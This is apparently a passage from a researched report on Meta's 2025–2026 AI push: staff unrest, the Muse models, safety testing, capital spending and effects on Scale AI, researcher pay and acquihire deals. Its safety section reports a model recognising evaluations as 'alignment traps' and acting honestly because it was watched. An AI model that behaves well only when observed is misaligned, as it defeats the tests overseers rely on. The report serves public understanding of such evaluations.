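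The anger centred on Applied AI, a unit of about 6,500 people that supports the company's model-building. Stan (2026) reports in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that Meta had drafted experienced engineers into it to label data, and that some staff called it "the gulag". In June an employee took over a livestream open to thousands of colleagues and insulted a senior executive. The unit had up to 50 workers for each manager, so unhappy staff had few managers to complain to. A year after paying more than $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, Meta was assigning its own software engineers to similar work. One plausible reason is that models had become so good at coding that only skilled programmers could still write useful examples for them.

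Staff also objected to software that Meta was installing on US employees' computers. It recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots to train AI agents to use a computer as people do. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Bosworth, the technology chief, imagined agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Meta had just laid off a tenth of the company, so employees could easily conclude that the software was collecting data to train agents to replace them.

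Bosworth admitted in another memo that Meta had done an "atrocious job" of introducing the changes. Zuckerberg wrote to staff in June that "we've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more". He said Meta would try to find new roles for people it had reassigned to training models, would cut back the very large teams under single managers, and expected no more company-wide layoffs that year. He also offered a July hackathon and more money for team events, and Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era* also mentions better-stocked kitchens. Both men regretted how Meta had carried out the reorganisation, but neither abandoned it.

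### The Muse models

Meta released TBD Lab's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after creating the lab. It never released the Llama 4.1 and 4.2 models that Zuckerberg had promised in June 2025, and instead started a new series under the Muse name.

Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it had rebuilt its pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from raw data. To compare the old and new methods, its researchers trained a series of small models, fitted a curve relating computing power to performance, and estimated how much computing power each method needed to reach a given level. The new method needed less than a tenth as much as Llama 4 Maverick. This is Meta's own measurement, and Maverick was a weak baseline by 2026, but it is the most direct evidence that the new team improved the underlying method rather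 than merely spending more.

Meta admitted that Muse Spark still trailed in coding and long autonomous tasks. A "Contemplating" mode, in which several copies of the model reason in parallel, scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic subjects. Outsiders had reason to distrust Meta's figures after the Llama 4 episode, but The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported that independent tests also showed the company closing the gap with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta's shares rose 6% that day.

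Muse Spark was a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Four months later, Meta began releasing some models openly again.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed |
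| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open |

Muse Glimmer is a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. Zuckerberg released them with a 6,500-word essay, "The Future is for Everyone", in which he argued that the greatest danger from AI is one entity having too much control. He also complained that US restrictions help foreign labs, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026). *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) points out that a Meta model had hacked another company only days before.

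Muse Spark Open followed in October and is much larger. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that it runs on a high-end Apple desktop computer. Meta launched Muse Wonder in the same week but kept it closed. By late 2026, Meta's policy was therefore to sell access to its best model and give away an older or smaller one. This policy is very different from the position in the 2024 essay, but it fits the word "careful" used in July 2025 fairly well.

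The Muse app, an assistant that works across a person's other apps and continues tasks in the background, came out in the United States on 8 September. It passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks and became the most popular free app in Apple's store, Witman reports. It is the closest thing so far to the personal superintelligence described in the memo. Such an assistant is more useful the more it knows about its user, which raises a question about privacy. Zuckerberg wrote in August that people should have a fully private mode that even Meta cannot see into. Meta's policies then let it train on nearly every conversation with its existing assistant, Meta AI, although it had recently added an incognito mode, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

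By the end of 2026, Meta again had a competitive model, Muse Wonder, but not a leading one. Meta claimed in its launch post that the model achieved state-of-the-art results on personal and professional tasks it carries out as an agent. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave it 44 on its Intelligence Index in autumn 2026, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison is slightly unfair to Meta, because Anthropic released its model four weeks later and the firm tested that model at its highest setting. The firm also tested the standard Muse Wonder rather than the stronger Muse Wonder Full. *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Meta offered the Full version only to subscribers of its coding service, Muse Code. But 21 points is a wide gap, and no published independent score shows that the Full version closes it.

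### Safety testing

Meta published much more about the safety of the Muse models than it had for Llama 4. With Muse Spark it issued a revised set of rules, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which defines the dangers to test for and the level of risk at which Meta may release a model. Meta tested Muse Spark for risks involving biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, both before and after adding protections, and concluded that it was safe to release.

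Two outside firms also examined the model. Irregular, a security company, found that the model could carry out some well-known attack techniques individually but could not yet complete a full attack, which matched Meta's own view. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers only that model, so it has little bearing on the August hacking incident if a later model was responsible.

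Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen, meaning that the model often recognised it was being tested. In some cases the model identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it. A model that behaves well for this reason may behave differently when it believes nobody is checking. Meta followed up and found signs that awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, according to its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities, and Meta decided that the finding should not block the release. That decision is defensible for a model of modest abilities, but the same tests will be less useful for a stronger model that recognises them as easily.

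Before protections, Muse Spark 1.1 reached the "high risk" threshold in some of the areas Meta tested, though not in loss of control. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) concludes that several layers of protection reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". The type of protection matters for Meta's return to open weights. Some protections work inside the model, such as removing dangerous material from its training data. Others are filters that Meta runs around the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave those out. Further training can also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A finding that a model is safe on Meta's servers therefore does not show that its weights are safe to release.

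### Spending and Wang's warning

Meta spent far more on computing infrastructure than on the recruits' pay. Its capital spending, mostly on data centres and chips, was $72.2 billion in 2025. In January 2026 the company forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, and by October it had raised the forecast to between $135 billion and $145 billion. The midpoint of the October range is nearly twice the 2025 figure and about ten times the price of the Scale stake.

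Wang recalled that Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, took him aside several times at an executive meeting in Hawaii in late 2025. According to Witman, she told him that if the model failed, it would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Zuckerberg remembered asking Wang at about the same time whether he was sure it would work, before Meta wrote a cheque for "$100 billion or $200 billion".

On 22 November 2026, Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design their own successors without limits. The post had more than 8 million views within half a day, according to *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jon Favreau, once Barack Obama's chief speechwriter,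 and the conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly responded with alarm.

Sixteen months earlier, Zuckerberg had presented self-improving systems as good news. Wang rejected the view that superintelligence is inevitable and wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, but he did not call for Meta to stop building self-improving systems. After the backlash, he cited two signs of restraint at Meta: a months-long delay in launching a Muse model, and Zuckerberg's wish that most computing power should serve customers rather than AI that improves itself. Neither is a firm limit, because companies also delay models that are not yet good enough, and Meta can change how it divides its computing power at any time.

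## Effects on Scale AI, researchers' pay and startup deals, June 2025 to December 2026

Google was Scale's largest customer when Meta bought its stake, and it began talking to other suppliers the same week. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024 and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, according to a Reuters report published by Ada Derana, *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). Five people told Reuters that Google now wanted to leave Scale. Microsoft was also pulling back, and one source said that Elon Musk's xAI was looking to leave.

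### What a data supplier can see

A lab that orders training data has to show its supplier a lot of unfinished work. Suppose a lab's new model keeps making mistakes in tax law. The lab describes the mistakes to the supplier, lets the supplier's workers try the unreleased model to find more, and pays accountants to write correct answers. It may also order a private set of test questions to check whether the next version is better. The supplier then knows what the lab is working on and roughly how far it has got. A competitor with that knowledge could order its own tax data months before the lab released anything, and one with the test questions could train on them.

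Google had the same reason to worry about Meta that Scale gives for refusing to sell to Chinese labs. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, a post on Scale's blog, Fenkell (2026) explains that the data reflects the priorities of the labs that commissioned it and shows where American models are heading.

Scale tried to reassure its customers within a week of the deal. In *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised that Meta would have no access to Scale's internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. They also said Wang would stay out of daily operations and, like any director, withdraw from matters where he had a conflict of interest. Droege, the interim chief executive, said on 1 July that Meta had "no preferential access" to anything, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s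 Independence After Meta Deal* (2025).

*Meta Befriends Scale AI*, however, lists "priority access" to Scale's data operations among the things Meta received. The contract is not public, but the two descriptions may concern different things, since a customer can get priority for workers without seeing other customers' files. Meta also agreed to increase its spending with Scale, by an amount Platformer described as dramatic, which would give it a larger share of the workforce even without priority access.

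The promises also did not cover what Wang already knew. He had run Scale for nine years, and he took about ten of its employees with him to Meta. They still owed Scale's customers confidentiality, but they could not forget which kinds of data a competitor was ordering in May. Later that June, Business Insider reported that Scale had kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open, which gave customers another reason for doubt. By July 2026, Scale was describing Wang as chairman of its board while he was also in charge of Meta's models.

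### Which customers left because of the deal

The evidence of a direct effect is strongest for Google. Google had been spreading its work among more suppliers for over a year, but Reuters' sources said the deal led it to try to get out of all its key contracts with Scale.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested just after the announcement that the company would keep working with Scale, but about a week later a spokesperson confirmed that it was phasing the work out. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reports that OpenAI said the wind-down had begun before the deal because, over the previous six to twelve months, it had come to need more specialised expertise than Scale could provide. OpenAI had an interest in denying that the deal had forced its decision, but Forbes and Reuters had both reported the earlier pullback from their own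 sources. The deal may have turned a reduction into a complete exit. OpenAI also spent far less with Scale than Google did, so its departure cost Scale less than the headlines suggested.

Scale assumed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would stop using it, according to a person who spoke to Platformer at the time.

Scale AI's competitors welcomed the deal. Garrett Lord, chief executive of Handshake, told Reuters that demand had tripled overnight, and the head of Labelbox predicted hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. Both executives were also promoting their companies. Investors were similarly optimistic about Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to write training data, and its valuation rose from $2 billion in February 2025 to $10 billion in October. But Mercor sold the specialised data that OpenAI had wanted before the deal, so it would probably have grown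 quickly anyway.

It is unclear how much of the lost business Scale won back. Dennis Cinelli, then its finance chief, said in November 2025 that the company still worked with "all the major AI labs and tech companies", according to CNBC's *Scale AI’s life after Meta deal has been rocky*. Scale's website did not list OpenAI, Google or xAI as customers at the time. In July 2026 Scale said only that it worked with "many of the major frontier labs".

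### Layoffs and a new line of business

In July 2025, a month after the deal, Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, and ended its work with 500 contractors. Droege told employees that Scale had expanded its generative AI data business too quickly over the previous year and added too many layers of management. He also mentioned shifts in the market. His explanation is plausible, because Scale had forecast that its revenue would more than double in 2025 and had hired accordingly. It is also convenient, because the mistake he described was made under his predecessor and he said little about the customers who had just left.

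Droege planned to rely less on the labs. Scale had a second business building AI applications for companies and governments. In a letter published days after the deal, Droege wrote that Scale had started this work years earlier and would now "double down" on it. The US Defense Department gave Scale two contracts that summer, for $99 million and $100 million. The $100 million is a maximum, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege*. Mayo Clinic, BP and the insurer Allianz became customers by the end of the year.

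Droege was interim chief executive for more than a year. In May 2026 Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) reported that people inside the company saw him as its long-term leader. But on 30 July Scale's board named Francis deSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive from 10 August. Wang, the chairman, welcomed him in the company's announcement (Scale AI, 2026). Scale expected its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026), though deSouza said demand for data labelling would keep growing.

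In early December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs in its frontier data team, which helps AI labs refine and test their models. A spokesman said the company was still investing in the business and was restructuring the team to suit its customers' changing needs. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026), which retells a Business Insider story, names OpenAI and Google among the labs the team serves. If that is current, at least some of their business came back, but it may describe the team's past customers.

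### What Scale earned in 2025

Scale has described its 2025 results in several ways that sound alike. It told Forbes that its revenue was just under $1 billion, up from $870 million in 2024. Its own review of the year cites "over $1B in new business" (Scale AI, 2026), and *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* gives a billion-dollar annual run rate (Heath, 2026).

Revenue is what a company earned for work it did during the year. New business normally means the total value of the contracts it signed, including work it will do later. A run rate is revenue from a recent month or quarter, scaled up to a full year. For example, a three-year, $90 million contract signed at the start of December 2025, with the work spread evenly, would add $90 million to Scale's new business, $2.5 million to its 2025 revenue and $30 million to a run rate based on December. The three claims can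 therefore all be true, but only the revenue figure measures what Scale earned in 2025.

That figure implies growth of just under 15%. A spokesperson told CNBC in August 2025 that Scale's 2024 revenue was "close to $1 billion", which would put growth close to zero, but the company has since given Forbes the lower number, which matches what Reuters heard from its sources. Growth of 15% is respectable for a company that lost its largest customer halfway through the year, but revenue was far short of the $2 billion Scale had forecast.

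Scale says that its data business grew strongly in 2025, did best in the second half and became profitable. But growth in data was probably modest, because the whole company's revenue grew by less than $130 million and some of that came from applications. Revenue from applications, which Droege put at $200 million to $300 million in September, more than doubled between the first and second halves of the year. Meta's larger orders may account for much of the growth in data, but Scale does not publish revenue by customer.

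Scale AI is in no immediate danger. It had $1 billion on its balance sheet in November 2025, and Axios counted more than 1,300 employees in May 2026. But it is unclear whether the company is still worth $29 billion, because no investor since Meta has publicly confirmed that price. Greg Martin of Rainmaker Securities, who arranges sales of private companies' shares, told CNBC that investors could not see how they would cash out and wondered whether Scale had already had its exit. Paul Vogel, the former Spotify executive who becomes Scale's finance chief in January 2027, thinks it is too early to discuss a public offering (Estrada, 2026, *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel*).

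### Pay at other labs

OpenAI lost the most researchers to Meta and changed its pay the most visibly. Mark Chen, its research chief, told staff at the end of June 2025 that executives were "recalibrating" pay. In August The Verge reported that OpenAI would pay one-off bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of the company. The bonuses ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million, to be paid in quarterly instalments over two years. Altman told employees that the company had been reviewing pay because of movement in the market. The amounts, the timing and Altman's explanation suggest that Meta's campaign was a main cause.

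OpenAI removed its vesting "cliff" in December 2025, after cutting it from twelve months to six in April, The Wall Street Journal reported. Many companies have a cliff, an initial period during which employees who leave get no shares. A recruit with $4.8 million in shares vesting monthly over four years who left after five months would get nothing under the six-month cliff, but would keep $500,000 in shares without it. Removing the cliff makes it less risky to join OpenAI, but it also lets new hires leave early with some of their shares, so it is better described as a recruiting measure than a retention measure. The April cut came before Meta's hiring campaign.

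OpenAI's pay was already rising steeply before Meta's hiring campaign, so Meta did not start the rise. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that OpenAI's stock-based pay grew more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion, which was more than its revenue that year. The Wall Street Journal put average stock-based pay for 2025 at about $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees, or about $6 billion in total. The total therefore grew by a little over a third in 2025, much more slowly than the year before. These totals depend heavily on how many people OpenAI hired and on the value of its shares, so they can't be used to isolate Meta's effect.

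Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Big Technology podcast in the summer of 2025 that the company would not match Meta's offers to individuals. He said Anthropic paid everyone at a given level on the same scale, and that it would be unfair to reward people for happening to be on Zuckerberg's list. He also said many of his employees had turned Meta down. Refusing to match offers was easier for Anthropic than it would have been for most employers, because its valuation was rising fast and its staff stood to gain by staying.

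Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2025 that the company was keeping its staff and attracting new people at healthy rates. CNBC reported that Google was losing researchers to other companies as well as Meta, and that Microsoft had hired about two dozen people from Google DeepMind in the first half of the year. About a fifth of the AI software engineers Google hired in 2025 were former employees.

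Data on movement between labs mostly predates the campaign. A May 2025 study by SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, found that Anthropic still had 80% of its employees after two years, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI. Meta therefore had the lowest retention of the four before it began making its offers, and Anthropic was recruiting from its competitors without nine-figure packages.

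*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* concludes that the campaign raised pay for AI engineers across the industry. There is good evidence of this for senior researchers at the few labs that train frontier models, and for OpenAI's technical staff more broadly. The evidence is weak for the far larger number of engineers who build products with these models, because it consists of a few very large offers.

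### Windsurf and Groq

Other companies soon made similar deals. Windsurf, a startup that made an AI coding tool, had agreed in the spring of 2025 to sell itself to OpenAI for about $3 billion, but the agreement fell through. On 11 July Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of its research staff. Google paid about $2.4 billion and got a non-exclusive licence to some of Windsurf's technology, but bought no shares.

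TechCrunch later reported that about half the money went to investors, who got back about five times the roughly $243 million they had put in. The other half went into pay packages for the 40 or so people who moved to Google, an average of $30 million each, though the founders received a large part of it.

About 250 employees stayed behind, and many learned at a staff meeting that day that the sale they expected would not happen. In an ordinary acquisition the buyer pays for all the shares, so an engineer with vested shares gets the same price per share as a founder. Google had bought no shares, and many of the remaining employees initially expected little or nothing. People close to the founders pointed out that the company still had more than $100 million, which it could have shared among them.

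Over the weekend Jeff Wang, Windsurf's new interim chief executive, negotiated a sale to Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, which the companies announced on Monday 14 July. Cognition took over the product, the brand and the remaining staff, and said every employee would share in the proceeds and vest faster. Three weeks later it laid off 30 of those employees and offered the other 200 or so nine months' pay to leave. The staff did better than they had feared on the Friday only because Windsurf found a second buyer.

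Nvidia's deal with Groq was much larger. Groq competes with Nvidia by designing chips for running trained models. Investors had valued it at $6.9 billion in September 2025. On 24 December it announced that Nvidia would license its technology and hire its founder Jonathan Ross and other leaders. CNBC reported a price of $20 billion. According to Axios, about 90% of Groq's employees were to move to Nvidia, which would pay cash for their vested shares and replace the unvested ones with its own stock. Shareholders were to receive about 85% of their money at once and the rest during 2026.

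| | Scale AI | Windsurf | Groq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Meta | Google | Nvidia |
| Date | June 2025 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| Reported price | $14.3 billion | $2.4 billion | $20 billion |
| Legal form | 49% non-voting stake | Non-exclusive licence | Non-exclusive licence |
| Staff who moved | About 10 people | About 40 people | About 90% |
| Rest of the company | Independent | Sold to Cognition | Independent, with a cloud service |

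Cinelli told CNBC that the Scale deal was not an acquihire, and the staffing figures support him. Scale kept its business and nearly all its staff, whereas Groq kept its name, its cloud service and perhaps a tenth of its workforce. The Scale deal probably encouraged the later ones by showing that a company could spend more than $14 billion on such a deal. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google had worked out this kind of deal in 2024, and Google turned to Windsurf because OpenAI's purchase of the company had collapsed.

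### Competition authorities

Companies call these licences "non-exclusive" because US merger rules can treat an exclusive licence as an asset purchase, which the parties may have to report in advance. Combining a non-exclusive licence with job offers usually avoids this requirement, as does taking a non-voting stake. The employees have already moved by the time the authorities can sue.

The US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept in 2024, and Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was looking into Google's deal with Character.AI. In January 2026 the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would examine acquihires to see whether companies were using them to escape review.

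British and European authorities went further in treating such deals as mergers. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ruled that hiring Inflection's team and licensing its technology amounted to a merger it could review, then cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor to matter. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but dropped the case that month after the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission could not take on deals too small for national authorities to review themselves. Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, had brought that court case over a purchase it made under deSouza, now Scale's chief executive. Germany's competition office also accepted that such a deal could count as a merger, but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for it to intervene.

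Defenders of these deals first cite their speed. Adobe spent fifteen months trying to buy the design company Figma before giving up in December 2023 under pressure from regulators, whereas Google hired Windsurf's leaders within days after a rival bid fell through. A startup that waits a year for regulators to decide may lose staff and customers. Investors who get their money back can also put it into new companies, some of which will compete with the buyer.

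But merger review is slow because regulators have to assess whether a purchase will harm competition, and these deals let the buyer act before they have done so. The concern is much more serious for Groq than for Inflection or Windsurf. Nvidia already dominated the market for AI chips, and it had abandoned its purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after the Federal Trade Commission sued to block it. Nvidia obtained the technology and most of the engineers of Groq, a competitor, without buying the company.

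The harm to employees is easier to avoid. Startup workers commonly accept lower salaries in return for shares, on the understanding that a sale will pay everyone who holds them. Windsurf's first deal broke that understanding, while Groq's reported terms largely kept it and Scale paid its employees for their vested shares. The deal structure allows a buyer to pay the employees it leaves behind but doesn't require it to, and most employees take no part in the negotiation.
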